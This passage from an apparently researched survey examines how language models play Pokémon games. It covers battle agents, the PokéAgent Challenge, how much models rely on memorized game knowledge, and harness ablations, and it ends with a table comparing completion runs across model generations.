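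With only 100 battles each, the last three setups' win rates of 54, 58 and 64 percent are too close to rank them. The switching rates are more convincing because they cover hundreds of switches. They are also better evidence than Gemini's stream that written reasoning can make this kind of behavior worse, since the researchers tested the same model with and without written reasoning. But written reasoning changes more than the tone, so the test doesn't show that alarmed language was the cause.

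PokéLLMon won 49 percent of 105 games against people on Showdown's public ranked ladder. It won only 3 of the 16 in which the opponent played for attrition, repeatedly healing a Pokémon with high defense. To beat this strategy, a player has to spend several turns strengthening an attacker before using it, but PokéLLMon kept choosing actions that helped immediately.

### Putting a model inside a search

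PokéChamp addresses this weakness by looking ahead with a minimax search. For each action the player could take, the search estimates the player's chances after each of the opponent's replies. It then picks the action that leaves the player with the best chances if the opponent makes the most damaging reply.

For example, suppose attacking gives the player a 70 percent chance of winning if the opponent stays in, but 30 percent if the opponent switches. If switching gives the player 50 and 45 percent in the same two cases, the search selects switching, because its worst case of 45 percent is better than the 30 percent for attacking.

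With nine actions on each side, one turn has 81 combinations and two turns have more than 6,500, before counting misses and other chance events. PokéChamp therefore uses a language model to suggest a few promising actions, predict the opponent's likely replies, and score the positions where the search stops. Ordinary code calculates damage and simulates the turns, using records of human games to estimate the opponent's hidden stats.

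With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 84 percent of its games against the strongest rule-based bot and 76 percent against PokéLLMon, which also used GPT-4o. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, it beat the GPT-4o version of PokéLLMon 64 percent of the time. Some pairings had only about 25 games, so these percentages are uncertain.

The code contributed a lot. A program that looked only one turn ahead, with no language model, won 44 percent of its battles against the rule-based bot, slightly more than PokéLLMon's 40 percent. The full system won 84 percent, which suggests that the model's judgment also helps, at least when code does the arithmetic.

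Against people, PokéChamp lost about a third of its games by running out of time and won 76 percent of the rest, or about half overall. The researchers estimate that it ranks among the top 10 to 30 percent of players, but that estimate excludes the losses on time. PokéChamp also struggled against stalling and constant switching. In live demonstrations, people who knew they were playing against it discovered and exploited its weakness against switching. Its first guess at what a human opponent would do was right only 13 to 16 percent of the time.

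### Wild Pokémon and simplified battles

*PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in Pokémon Red itself. The paper proposes a system to play the whole game but reports results only for its battle module. Given a level 15 Charmander, a level 15 Pidgey and five potions, the module fought 50 wild Pokémon in Mt. Moon. With DeepSeek-V3, it won an average of 40.4 battles, or 80.8 percent, over ten repetitions. An experienced human won 43.

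This high win rate came against weak opposition, as the wild Pokémon averaged only about level 8. The human's count ended when both Pokémon had fainted, so the test mostly measures how long a team can last without a Pokémon Center. Without items, the module's win rate was just 32.6 percent. When it couldn't choose to switch Pokémon, the rate fell to 58.8 percent, while preventing it from running away made almost no difference. Good switching helped the team last longer, which is also useful in the long caves of the public runs.

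Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually switched Pokémon once at the start of a battle and then stayed with its choice. GPT-4o attacked more and rarely switched, but won about as often as DeepSeek-V3, which switched frequently.

*Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (Jain, Jain and colleagues, December 2025) compared newer models in a simpler game, with three Pokémon per team and at most three moves each. The prompt included the full type chart and advice on when to switch, so the test measured how well the models applied rules rather than whether they remembered them. Gemini 2.5 Flash won 62 percent of 50 battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 71 percent, compared with 18 percent for random choices.

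The paper reports that turning off the models' reasoning lowered win rates by 15 percent, whereas in PokéLLMon written reasoning caused a small drop. This may be because newer models reason better. However, the paper's introduction attributes the 62 percent to Gemini Flash with reasoning on, while its results table lists the same figure with reasoning off.

The paper's tournament ranking is also weakly supported. Grok 4 Fast won 28 of its 40 games and Gemini won 26, which is far too close to name a winner. The paper says Grok dominated, but it lost 8 of 10 games to Gemini. It beat Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 by 10 games to 0 each.

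### Specialists beat language models

The largest comparison is the battle track of the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition that ran from July to December 2025. (Its other track was a race through the start of *Emerald*.) Karten and colleagues set up a separate Showdown server for AI players and used two rulesets, based on the first and ninth generations of Pokémon games. They provided a harness with minimax search for language-model players, as well as specialized neural networks trained on millions of games played by humans and computers.

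Specialist systems won easily. The top eight in each of the two rulesets qualified, and teams that extended the organizers' trained networks took 13 of the 16 spots. An independent trained network took one, and FoulPlay, a search program, took two. None of the top participants relied on a language model's reasoning. The strongest specialist systems could compete with top human players but weren't better than all of them.

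Weaker language models also showed "panic behavior". After a small tactical error, they made more mistakes and lost games they could still have won. This resembles GPT-4's panic switching, though an error triggered it instead of a strong opponent.

The competition also raises doubts about using general benchmarks to predict battle skill. Liu and colleagues found that better-rated chat models generally won more wild battles. Karten and colleagues compared 16 models and found that battle results correlated only loosely with other benchmarks. The correlation averaged 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the highest for any benchmark was 0.77. General ability may be enough to beat weak wild Pokémon, while beating a skilled opponent may require more specific abilities. But 16 models are too few to separate the two kinds of ability clearly.

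### What levels hide

In both the runs and the experiments, models usually choose a reasonable attack when given the relevant facts, but they neglect actions that pay off later. For example, PokéLLMon failed to build up an attacker against a stalling opponent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the Elite Four without the right items.

Bad tactics hurt a player more on Showdown than in the story. Showdown's rules keep either side from winning just by training longer, but a player in the story can keep training before a difficult battle and try again after losing. In the earlier example, a neutral attack from the level 20 Pokémon did 10 points of damage. At level 40, with twice the attack stat, the same move would do about 31. Even with a bad type matchup, it would do about 15, more than the neutral attack did at level 20.

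A model whose Pokémon have high enough levels can choose poor moves and still win. Beating the Champion shows that the model prepared a strong enough team, but not that it could beat a competent player with an equally strong team. A better test would start from a save file just before the Elite Four, with the team's levels matched to the opponents' and a fixed supply of items. Gemini's win in *Yellow Legacy* on the hard setting is closer to such a test than any ordinary run of *Red* or *Blue*.

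## Remembered game knowledge and reasoning during play

Language models learn from internet text, which includes more than twenty years of guides, wikis and forum posts about Pokémon. When a model makes a good move, readers often can't tell from the log whether it worked out what to do from the screen or recalled what a guide recommends.

At turn 78 of Hu's FireRed run, Claude Fable 5 wrote down a plan to walk north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel at the shop and take it back to the professor. The shop clerk handed over the parcel 141 turns later. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* points out that the name could not have come from the screen. The game was in Chinese, yet the model filled its notes with English place names such as Viridian and Pewter.

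### Plot, places and puzzles

Game knowledge comes in at least three kinds, and the models have very different amounts of each.

| Kind of knowledge | What models recalled | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The plot and the order of goals | Errands, gym leaders and story events, often well in advance | Some middle parts of the game, in early models |
| Where things are | The general location of HMs, the rough position of dungeon exits | Exact routes, doors and gaps in ledges |
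| How to solve a puzzle | Almost nothing | Boulder pushes, spinner routes, switch settings |

Newer models know the plot in detail. Hu found that Fable 5, playing Sapphire, had planned its route to the first gym by turn 298 and noted that its water Pokémon would have the advantage there. Before entering a forest at turn 539, it predicted a fight with a member of a criminal gang and a scene with a researcher. Before winning the first badge, it had listed most of the errands that follow. This fits the near-perfect recall of Red's events that *GameBoyWorlds* measured. Early models knew less. One viewer of the 2025 streams thought that Gemini had memorized the whole walkthrough but that Claude didn't know what to do after the third badge.

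The models' knowledge of places is patchier. It probably helped most with the tree in Cerulean City, where Gemini could search the east side from memory and use the harness's label to confirm which tree to cut. Later Claude models also remembered the tree, roughly where to find the HMs, and that a key is on the fifth floor of Silph Co. Remembering where an HM is can save a player from questioning everyone in several towns.

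But a model doesn't always use such facts. Opus 4.5 knew what the Gold Teeth were for but walked past them, as it did with most items on the ground.

In two of Hu's runs, the model knew the plot but not the map. In Crystal, Fable 5 knew the name of the next town and the errand beyond it, but never got across the first road. Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* describes a similar gap. Kimi K3 expected the shop clerk to hand over the parcel and the rival to choose a Pokémon with a type advantage, but it had to learn by trial and error whether the laboratory was to the north or south and how to get around the ledges on the first road. Hu calls this "outline-level" memory, compared with Fable 5's "script-level" memory of Kanto.

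After 1,999 actions, Kimi K3 was midway through Viridian Forest with no badges. Fable 5 had reached that point in about 700. Hu takes the difference as a sign that remembering the map greatly affects progress. That may be right, but the two models probably also differ in vision and reasoning, and Kimi K3 lost several hundred actions to a mistake in its notes.

The models have almost no knowledge of puzzle solutions. People who followed the Claude stream closely saw little or no sign of it, and Claude's long stalls support their observation. Opus 4.6 solved its first boulder puzzle by trying every tile it could reach, and it didn't know in advance what a switch looked like. Guides cover these puzzles, but often with annotated maps, and a written list of moves works only from one starting square. This may be why the models can use so little of what the guides contain.

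Solving a puzzle is therefore better evidence of reasoning than following the plot. Gemini's escape from the Cycling Road is the clearest case. *Gemini 2.5* argues that the solution can't have leaked from training data, because the trap was caused by Zhang's software and never occurs in the ordinary game. Gemini still had to know what Fly does, and it thought of using Fly only after four hours of failed attempts, so it may have found the solution partly by elimination.

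Another of Google's examples is weaker. Gemini wanted to catch an Abra, which tends to teleport away, and planned to paralyze it with a Pikachu first. The plan worked after several attempts, but guides often advise paralyzing a Pokémon before throwing a ball.

### When memory misled

Many false memories come from a different Pokémon game. The series reuses characters, towns and items, so a model can easily apply a fact about one version to another. Gemini spent a long time searching for Tea, an item from the remakes. The roofs in Cerulean City are blue on the Claude stream, and each Claude model at first mistook the Pokémon Center there for a shop because it expected the red roof of later games. Opus 4.7 made this mistake even though it had noticed the word "Poké" on the building.

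Smaller models confuse game versions more badly. Hu ran a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on Crystal. It mistook its location for Professor Oak's laboratory in Pallet Town, where Red begins, although Crystal begins in another region. Fable 5 made a milder error in Sapphire, calling the game Ruby throughout its notes. The two versions have different villains, so it wrote "Team Aqua/Magma" to cover both. The error did no harm, but Fable 5 never checked the screen to see which version it was playing.

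A model can also remember the plot correctly but lose track of how far it has got. When Kimi K3 rewrote its notes, it dropped the line recording that it had delivered the parcel. It then relied on its memory of the game and wrote that its next task was to get the parcel from the shop clerk. It walked back to Pallet Town and spent nearly an hour around the laboratory and the front door of the player's house. The detour cost about $2 and ended when the model noticed that it already had two Pokémon and concluded that the opening of the game was over.

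### When a wrong line outweighs a known fact

In the opposite failure, a model has learned the right answer but relies on false information in its context. For example, the three models in *Research Notes* kept mistaking an aide for Professor Oak.

*claude plays pokemon* mentions that the system prompt on the Claude stream reminds the model not to trust its own knowledge. This reminder may have made the problem worse. Mistakes like the one about roof colors are a good reason to include it, but a model that discounts everything it knows about the game has less reason to doubt a false note. When Claude 3.7 decided that the Cerulean gym was the burgled house, for example, knowledge of the game could have corrected it. Nobody has tested whether Claude would have made fewer such mistakes without the reminder.

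Kimi K3's recovery shows the benefit of letting the two kinds of information correct each other. It rejected its own notes based on its knowledge of how the game begins and the team it could see. In FireRed, Fable 5 similarly wrote from memory that the rival would choose Charmander, then waited for the screen to confirm it before moving on. Checking remembered facts against the game seems more useful than banning their use.

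### The newcomer prompt

The prompt for Gemini's second run of Blue told the model to play as a newcomer. Google's researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations from training data and to get a cleaner test of whether Gemini could reason its way through the game.

They write that the prompt "appears to have at least partially worked", but don't count the hallucinations it prevented or the times it may have kept Gemini from using helpful knowledge. The second run also used a newer version of the model, which could have reduced hallucinations by itself.

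The run did not cleanly separate reasoning from remembered game knowledge. The system prompt still identified the game as Pokémon Blue, which is a strong cue to recall it. The critic was a bigger problem because every 25 turns it gave the player a section of advice called "Walkthrough", which Zhang says in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* came from Gemini's own training data. Over 36,801 steps, that amounts to more than 1,400 walkthroughs. Even a player that followed the newcomer instruction perfectly would still have received remembered advice from another copy of the same model.

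Hu's FireRed run also suggests that a prompt can change how much a model relies on its memory of Pokémon but can't erase that memory. The run's prompt had a rule in capital letters against relying on memorized knowledge of Pokémon. On Route 3, Fable 5 still recognized a boy from his famous line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he would use. Hu argues that nobody could enforce such a rule strictly, because a model needs prior knowledge even to recognize a dialog box or a health bar.

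A developer could measure the prompt's effect by running the same model many times from the same saved games, with and without the instruction, and counting its false claims about the game. This would show whether the prompt reduces hallucinations, but not how well Gemini would play a game it had never read about.

### Tests that change the game

To separate a model's reasoning from its memory of a game, researchers have to change the parts it may remember. Fan-made games do this most thoroughly because they can replace the plot, map and puzzles all at once. Measured in hours of human play, Fable 5 got about a third as far in the fan-made *Team Rocket Edition* as in FireRed, although *Team Rocket Edition* also had a harder opening map.

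Hu judged that the model never misunderstood the story during that run, even though it had no guide to remember. But it recorded repeated conversations 34 times, compared with 6 in FireRed, and kept returning to places it had already visited. Reading the dialogue seems to have made up for much of the missing plot knowledge, but the model had nothing to replace knowledge of the map. Some remembered knowledge still applied, because the game reuses a warehouse from FireRed, and Fable 5 correctly recalled that the original had doors with passwords.

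Hu's planned version of FireRed with a rearranged map would change less at once, so a slower run would suggest that the map was the cause. However, the model might slow down either because its memories of Kanto no longer helped or because it followed them to the wrong places. A third version with different town names could help separate these effects, since the model would have fewer cues to recall Kanto.

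Randomized items would test a narrower kind of knowledge. Many players already use programs called randomizers to shuffle a game's contents. If the captain of the S.S. Anne gave the player a Potion and the HM for Cut was somewhere else, a model that relied on memory would still go to the ship first, while one that reasoned well would notice the change and search more widely. Keeping the map and battles the same would make a difference in time easier to interpret. None of the runs described so far used this design.

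In another comparison, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) paired Blue with *Tuxemon*, a little-known open-source game of the same type that they estimate appears less often in training data. Their benchmark, *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, is about finishing games quickly. In this part of it, ten models each edited a recording of button presses instead of playing from the screen. The original recording reached the first gym, and each model had 200 turns to make it faster. After each edit, the model learned whether the new recording still reached the gym, along with its time or how far it got.

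On Blue, every model produced at least one faster recording, but none saved more than 1 percent. On Tuxemon, GLM 5.3 saved 6.9 percent and Grok 4.6 saved 5.9 percent, while four of the ten models never submitted a recording that reached the gym. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two games was −0.18, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one.

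The evidence for this is weak. With only ten models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. The gains on Blue were also so small that the ranking there may be mostly noise, which would hide any real relationship. The four failures on Tuxemon are more suggestive, because those models started with a working recording and their edits kept breaking it. But Tuxemon may be more sensitive to changes in timing. Editing a recording is also very different from exploring a cave, so the study provides little evidence of how much memory helped on the streams.

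### Did the labs train on Pokémon?

Some people suspect that Anthropic trained Claude specifically to do well at Pokémon, perhaps by adding more text about the games or images from them to its training data, or by having it practice playing. Hu points out that Anthropic had a motive, since its Pokémon stream was a public showcase. One follower of the stream raised the same possibility after Opus 4.7's win, because labs often train for tests they expect people to use.

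The precision of Fable 5's memory made Hu more suspicious. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrongly named Chikorita, Totodile and Treecko as the three starting Pokémon in FireRed. Those are starters from Johto and Hoenn, while FireRed is set in Kanto. Fable 5 remembered much smaller details correctly, but it is probably far larger than the Qwen model, and larger models tend to remember more. Fable 5 also knew the plot of Sapphire in detail, although the Claude stream never featured that game. Its knowledge of Sapphire fits ordinary training on public guides better than special preparation for Red.

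Hu proposes giving Claude, GPT, Gemini and several small models the same quiz on obscure facts, such as which Pokémon the boy on Route 3 uses first. If all the large models did well, size and public text would be enough to explain Fable 5's memory, but the suspicion would be stronger if only Claude did well. Hu has not reported results.

Followers of the stream have given several reasons to doubt that Anthropic trained earlier Claude models on the game. Anthropic could have started such training much sooner, and the models improved gradually. It also kept its harness limited after Google and OpenAI had finished the game, which would be odd for a company that mainly wanted to win. When a reader suggested that Opus 4.5 recognized Erika because it had seen more Pokémon images, Bradshaw agreed this was possible but said memorization alone would not have helped earlier models, which couldn't clearly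 see things they already knew about.

The models' failures are stronger evidence against targeted training. If Opus 4.6 had practiced Red, it would probably not have spent months in Victory Road without reliably recognizing a switch. The Claude models that played on the stream therefore seem unlikely to have been trained specifically on the game, though it would be hard to rule out a few extra images or guides in their training data.

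Fable 5 is a harder case because it finished FireRed from screenshots alone. Karten (2026), who also worked on the PokéAgent Challenge, wrote that Anthropic was not alone in training models to play games from images. Karten's group had done this with a small Qwen model before Fable 5's win, and Karten welcomed the new result as a scaled-up version of that work. This is an outside researcher's interpretation, and Hu found no evidence for or against targeted training.

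Practice on many games would teach a model to read screens and explore, skills it could use in an unfamiliar game, whereas practice on FireRed could mostly teach it the map. Testing a model on the rearranged map would distinguish these effects better than Hu's quiz, because a model can learn to play better without learning any new facts about Pokémon. A model with general skill should still find its way on the rearranged map, while one that depended on FireRed's map would lose much of its advantage.

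## Comparisons that change one thing at a time

The public runs can't show how much of a result comes from the model, because the harness and often the game changed along with it. Some researchers have therefore kept one harness and swapped the model, or kept the model and changed what the harness provides. Most of these tests end at the first gym, since full playthroughs cost too much to repeat. The tests are therefore weak evidence about places like Silph Co. and Victory Road, where the public runs lost much more time.

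| Test | Game and goal | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Notes* | Red, early areas | Model, then aids | No clear best model |
| *Orak* | Red, first badge | Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o |
| Zhang's image test | Blue, part of one run | Screen images removed | Little difference |
| Karten and colleagues | Emerald, first badge | Model, then harness | Gemini 3 Flash fastest |
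| Fujinuma and colleagues | Blue, first badge | Model | Claude Opus 5 fastest |

### Claude, Gemini and o3 on one harness

In April 2025, Bradshaw's friend ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Red with nearly the same harness, an extended version of Hershey's public code. *Research Notes* doesn't name a winner. The friend wouldn't rank Claude above Gemini because Claude's vision was so poor, but wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better. o3 produced some of the most impressive play. It remembered the opening of the game and once got its first Pokémon about as fast as possible. But it also held on to its mistakes so firmly that the friend thought it might get stuck forever.

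These judgments are informal, with no counts of attempts or times, and the experimenter kept changing the harness. They still weaken the comparison that *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* examined that same month, when Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude on the streams. With similar tools, the experimenter saw no such gap in the early game.

Even this shared harness had to differ a little for each model, because a strictly identical format would have handicapped two of the three. Claude received the game state as about seven separate pieces of text. Gemini didn't reliably take in the screenshot unless the text before it was one continuous block. o3 often missed information returned by a tool call, so the experimenter put it in a separate message.

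Small settings can have similar effects. In an early run on Hu's harness, a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply cut the model off mid-reasoning 32 times, losing its button presses each time. Even when every model has the same limit, it does the most harm to models that reason at length.

Models also differ in how many buttons they press at a time, so a step can cover different amounts of play even on the same harness. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that Claude Fable 5 entered an average of 3.3 button presses at a time. In informal runs on the same harness, Claude Opus 4.8 never entered more than three, and a small Qwen model pressed a single button 60 percent of the time.

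In the April 2025 tests, 2,000 steps took a few hours and cost about $30. That was typically enough to choose a Pokémon and reach the next city, or to make a decent attempt at Viridian Forest. o3's long stay at an imaginary Pokémon Center cost roughly eight times the usual rate. The experimenter expected Mt. Moon to take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500, although the usual rate gives only $750. At either price, repeating the test often enough to rank the models would have been expensive.

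### Orak's scores

*Orak* found clearer differences. On Pokémon Red, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 scored 63.9 and GPT-4o scored 38.9. The score measures how many of 12 story events the model triggers, the last of which is defeating Brock. If a score of 100 means all 12 events, Gemini triggered ten on average.

Claude's score corresponds to about 7.7 events and GPT-4o's to about 4.7. A single attempt can't trigger a fraction of an event, so these must be averages. All three scores are consistent with averaging three attempts, though other numbers of attempts are possible. Gemini's average of ten events also doesn't show whether it ever beat Brock, because it might have won in some attempts and stopped much earlier in others.

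The scores mostly compare how well the models make decisions, not how well they read the screen. *Orak* describes the player's location, team, items and battles in text, and lets the model choose high-level tools instead of individual buttons. This may be why Gemini leads Claude by less than it did on the streams, where only Gemini had a full map. But a single repeated mistake can also determine a score, as it did for o3-mini, which scored zero.

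In Zhang's harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro also planned longer routes than 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro got much further in Crystal than 2.5 Pro.

### Removing the picture

Zhang removed the screen images during part of Gemini's first run. This was an ablation, a test that takes away one component and leaves the rest unchanged. Gemini played about as well as before, which seems to suggest that a model doesn't need vision to play Pokémon.

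However, the model could barely read the screen, and the harness still gave it the same information as text, so it lost little without the images. The test also covered only part of one run, and nobody published error counts with and without them.

*Orak*, a study of 15 models, reached a similar conclusion. It varied the visual input in some of its games and concluded that models did not yet benefit enough from images. That result covers several kinds of games, so it isn't specific to Pokémon.

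Removing the harness's other aids would have hurt performance much more in 2025. In *Research Notes*, models without colored squares spent a lot of time trying to walk through walls. By mid-2026, Fable 5 no longer needed such aids in FireRed. How much a picture helps thus depends on how well the model interprets images and on what else the harness provides.

Developers' descriptions of their harnesses don't reliably show what a model receives. Hu studied nine well-known open-source harnesses for Pokémon and found that some described as using only the screen also copied coordinates from the game's memory. In one, the screenshot never reached the model. Only one harness gave the model just screenshots, and that harness had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

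### Adding aids one by one

The experimenter in *Research Notes* began with Hershey's basic code and added aids when the models got into trouble.

| Aid | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tool for walking to a chosen square | Claude seldom used it |
| Coordinates on the screenshot | Claude was better at naming the square it meant |
| Labels the model could attach to places | A small gain, with occasional harmful mistakes |
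| Marks on squares already visited | A slight effect, until the prompt suggested a search method |
| Colors for open and blocked squares | Fewer attempts to walk through objects |
| A critic | Helped more than it hurt |
| Text maps drawn by the model | Probably did more harm than good |

The labels both helped and hurt the models. Once Claude had labeled a Pokémon Center, it no longer forgot where the building was while trying to get in. But when a model labeled ordinary ground as an entrance, the label could distract it for hundreds of actions. The experimenter also had to tell the models forcefully to label each door after going through it, so the gain came from the tool and the instruction together.

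The colored squares seem to have mattered most. The experimenter concluded that the models needed them to get around with even vague competence, and called this perhaps the biggest dirty secret of the runs. Even with the squares, the models mistook open ground for buildings.

This is useful evidence about what models lacked in early 2025, but it doesn't measure each aid's contribution, because the experimenter usually left an aid in place when adding the next and rewrote the prompt throughout. Labels might have helped less if the colored squares had come first. Measuring the labels' contribution would require many attempts from the same saved game, half with the full harness and half with only the labels removed.

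### The race through Emerald

Every entrant in the speedrunning track of the PokéAgent Challenge had to get from the start of *Pokémon Emerald* to a win over Roxanne, the first gym leader, as fast as possible. The organizers divided the route into 15 milestones and ranked entrants by how many they reached. They ranked those who finished by time.

Unlike in the public streams, the game kept running while an agent was thinking, so slow reasoning lost time even if it led to a good move. An agent received the screen image and some facts about its team, but not the state of puzzles, the position of moving obstacles or its Pokémon's moves.

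Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished. Karten and colleagues also timed people and ran several models on their own harness.

| Player | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | – | 18 min |
| Heatz, first place | Networks trained from programs that a language model wrote | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners, second place | Networks trained by trial and error | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
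| Average human players | – | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys, third place | Language model with route-finding code | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
| Deepest, fifth place | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guide and tools | 2 h 4 min 29 s |
| Organizers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | About 2 h 24 min on average |
| Organizers' harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

The winning system used a language model mainly for preparation. The model first split the route into small goals and wrote a test for each, so that software could detect when the player had reached the goal. It then wrote a program to play each stretch. When a program failed, the model read a log and corrected either the program or the goal.

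Once all the programs worked, Heatz trained neural networks to imitate them and then to improve through practice. The networks found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and moved through menus faster. They also ran quickly, with Heatz averaging 1.5 seconds per step over 1,608 steps. Deepest took only 649 steps and would have won if the ranking had used steps instead of time, but it needed about 11.5 seconds for each one.

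The top two systems were trained on the route, an advantage that a language model playing from general knowledge doesn't have. Their wins show that a small network can learn this part of *Emerald* very well, but not that it could play the rest of the game or another one.

### Separating the harness from the model

Karten and colleagues describe each system by the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, how it reviews its own play, and any special training. To compare models, they kept all of these the same and ran five leading models on their own harness. The harness included route-finding code and a main agent that could call helpers to handle battles and puzzles, get unstuck, and check whether a goal was complete.

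Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, although Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions. GPT-5.2 was slower than both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone but cost three to four times as much as the Gemini models. Because the clock kept running, the times depend on the speed of each company's servers as well as the quality of the model's decisions, and a change in server speed alone could change the ranking by time.

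The variation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs matters at least as much as the ranking. Its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same game and harness. Most public results come from a single run each, so a twofold or even threefold difference between two models could be luck, at least for models as inconsistent as Sonnet 4.5.

Karten and colleagues then tried harnesses built for programming: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These had similar game information and similar tools for pressing buttons and finding routes, but they relied on ordinary context for memory and had no helpers to review play. The models often misjudged how far they had got and lost track of where they were in the sequence of milestones. This suggests that memory and review matter, but both changed at once, so the test can't separate their effects.

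When the organizers gave their agent access to Pokémon wikis, it sometimes played worse because it found contradictory advice or applied a tip meant for another version of the game. They left the wikis out of the final comparison.

The results from different teams show how much a suitable harness can compensate for a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash in Deepest's harness finished about 20 minutes faster than the newer Gemini 3 Flash averaged in the organizers' harness. Zhang had found Gemini 2.5 Flash poor at planning routes, but Deepest's harness used ordinary code to plan them. Deepest also supplied a guide to each milestone and pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a team can submit its best run and the organizers reported an average.

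The paper is less reliable about the public streams. It describes them as having no explicit way for a model to evaluate its own decisions, but both Claude and Gemini had critics for this purpose in spring 2025.

It also calls a harness "a prerequisite for any progress" in *Emerald*, because models without one wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. That was true of the models Karten and colleagues tested, but Fable 5 later won the equivalent badge in *Sapphire* with Hu's minimal harness.

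### Frames to the first badge

Fujinuma and colleagues ran newer models on Pokémon Blue and counted frames, the pictures a Game Boy draws about 60 times a second. All models played through OpenCode, a program for coding agents, and used the most reasoning available to them. The course had 13 milestones before the first badge.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time | Compared with the record |
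|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | About 40,435 | 11 min | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 min | 4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 min | 7 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 min | 12 times |

Scoring only whether a model got the badge would have given all three models the same result. Counting frames also avoids the problem that steps can contain different numbers of button presses. But it seems to leave out the time a model spends thinking while the game waits, so Opus 5 probably took much longer than 45 minutes of real time.

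The human record is a demanding comparison. In *Emerald*, average players took about 4.6 times as long as the top speedrunner to reach the first badge. If the ratio is similar in *Blue*, Opus 5 used about as much game time as an average player would. This is a rough estimate, because the two games have different openings and people's thinking time counts toward their total.

The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than the gap between two runs by Sonnet 4.5 in *Emerald*, so without repeated runs it is weak evidence that Opus 5 is the better player. Kimi K3's failure is also hard to interpret. It didn't reach Route 2 here, but in Hu's harness it got further, well into Viridian Forest in *FireRed*.

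Three models won a badge using OpenCode, although Karten and colleagues had found coding agents unsuited to *Emerald*. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but the game and the time rules also changed.

The models gained little when Fujinuma and colleagues had them edit a recording of Opus 5's run of *Blue*, and the setup may partly explain why. In *SuperTux*, a simple running and jumping game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortened a 9,498-frame recording to only 9,428 frames when it could test one new version per turn, but to 1,847 when it could test up to 200. The models could not test versions in batches in *Blue*, so the tiny gains there don't show that they had run out of ideas.

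The starting recording may have held the models back. It was slow but it worked, which apparently kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro from looking for a much better route. With no recording to copy, and still only one test per turn, the model built a *SuperTux* run of 1,918 frames.

### How much a harness can do

In later work, Karten and colleagues let a model build its own harness during play. The model began without memories, prepared tools or advice about the game. It could save what it learned, write reusable skills, create helper agents and rewrite its own prompt, all without restarting the game. It reached early and middle milestones in *Red* and *Emerald*.

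The researchers found that these revisions closed most of the gap between a bare harness and a hand-built one. The method worked only if the model was already good enough to make useful changes. As in the Crystal race, the result therefore reflects both how well the model plays and how well it builds tools.

With enough outside help, even a small model can finish *Pokémon Red*. Jev, a small decision model, did so in September 2026. A guide supplied its next steps, RAM data replaced much of the visual information it would otherwise have needed, and route-finding code plotted its path through the maps. Claude and Gemini had lost most of their time on these tasks.

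Jev still had to make choices, but finishing the game does not show that it could have explored Mt. Moon from screenshots or worked out where to find the Card Key. Replacing Jev with a larger model, and then with a simple set of fixed rules, while keeping the same guide and code would show how much Jev contributed. If the fixed rules also finished the game, the harness would account for most of the result.

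## Step counts and completion times across model generations

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* after 813 hours. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had finished *FireRed*, a remake of nearly the same game, in about 50 hours. Models got faster, but the runs also differ in developer, game and harness, so better models don't account for all of the sixteenfold gap.

In the last column of the table, "strong" means a map of explored areas plus other aids, "medium" means fewer aids or ones the model built itself, and "minimal" means screenshots without game data. These labels are rough judgments. An asterisk marks an estimate or a figure that differs between sources.

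| Model | Date | Game | Farthest point | Steps | Hours | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, Anthropic's test | Feb. 2025 | Red | Third badge | About 35,000 | 140* | Medium |
| Claude 3.7, third public run | Spring 2025 | Red | Third badge | Over 215,000 | – | Medium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 1 | March–May 2025 | Blue | Completion | 106,500* | 813* | Strong, changed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, run 2 | May–June 2025 | Blue | Completion | 36,801 | 406.5 | Strong |
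| o3 | 2025 | Red | Completion | 18,184 | Over 360 | Strong |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Red | Completion | 6,470 | About 168 | Strong |
| GPT-5.1 | Late 2025 | Crystal | Completion | 9,454 | 108 | Medium |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Crystal | Final battle won | 24,200 | 424.5* | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | From late 2025 | Red | Victory Road | 230,000 | 1,400* | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Red | Victory Road | 30,000 to get there | – | Medium |
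| Gemini, later run | Early 2026 | Blue | Completion | – | – | Medium |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Red | Completion | 112,000* | – | Medium |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | FireRed | Completion | – | 50* | Minimal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | FireRed | Completion | – | – | Minimal |

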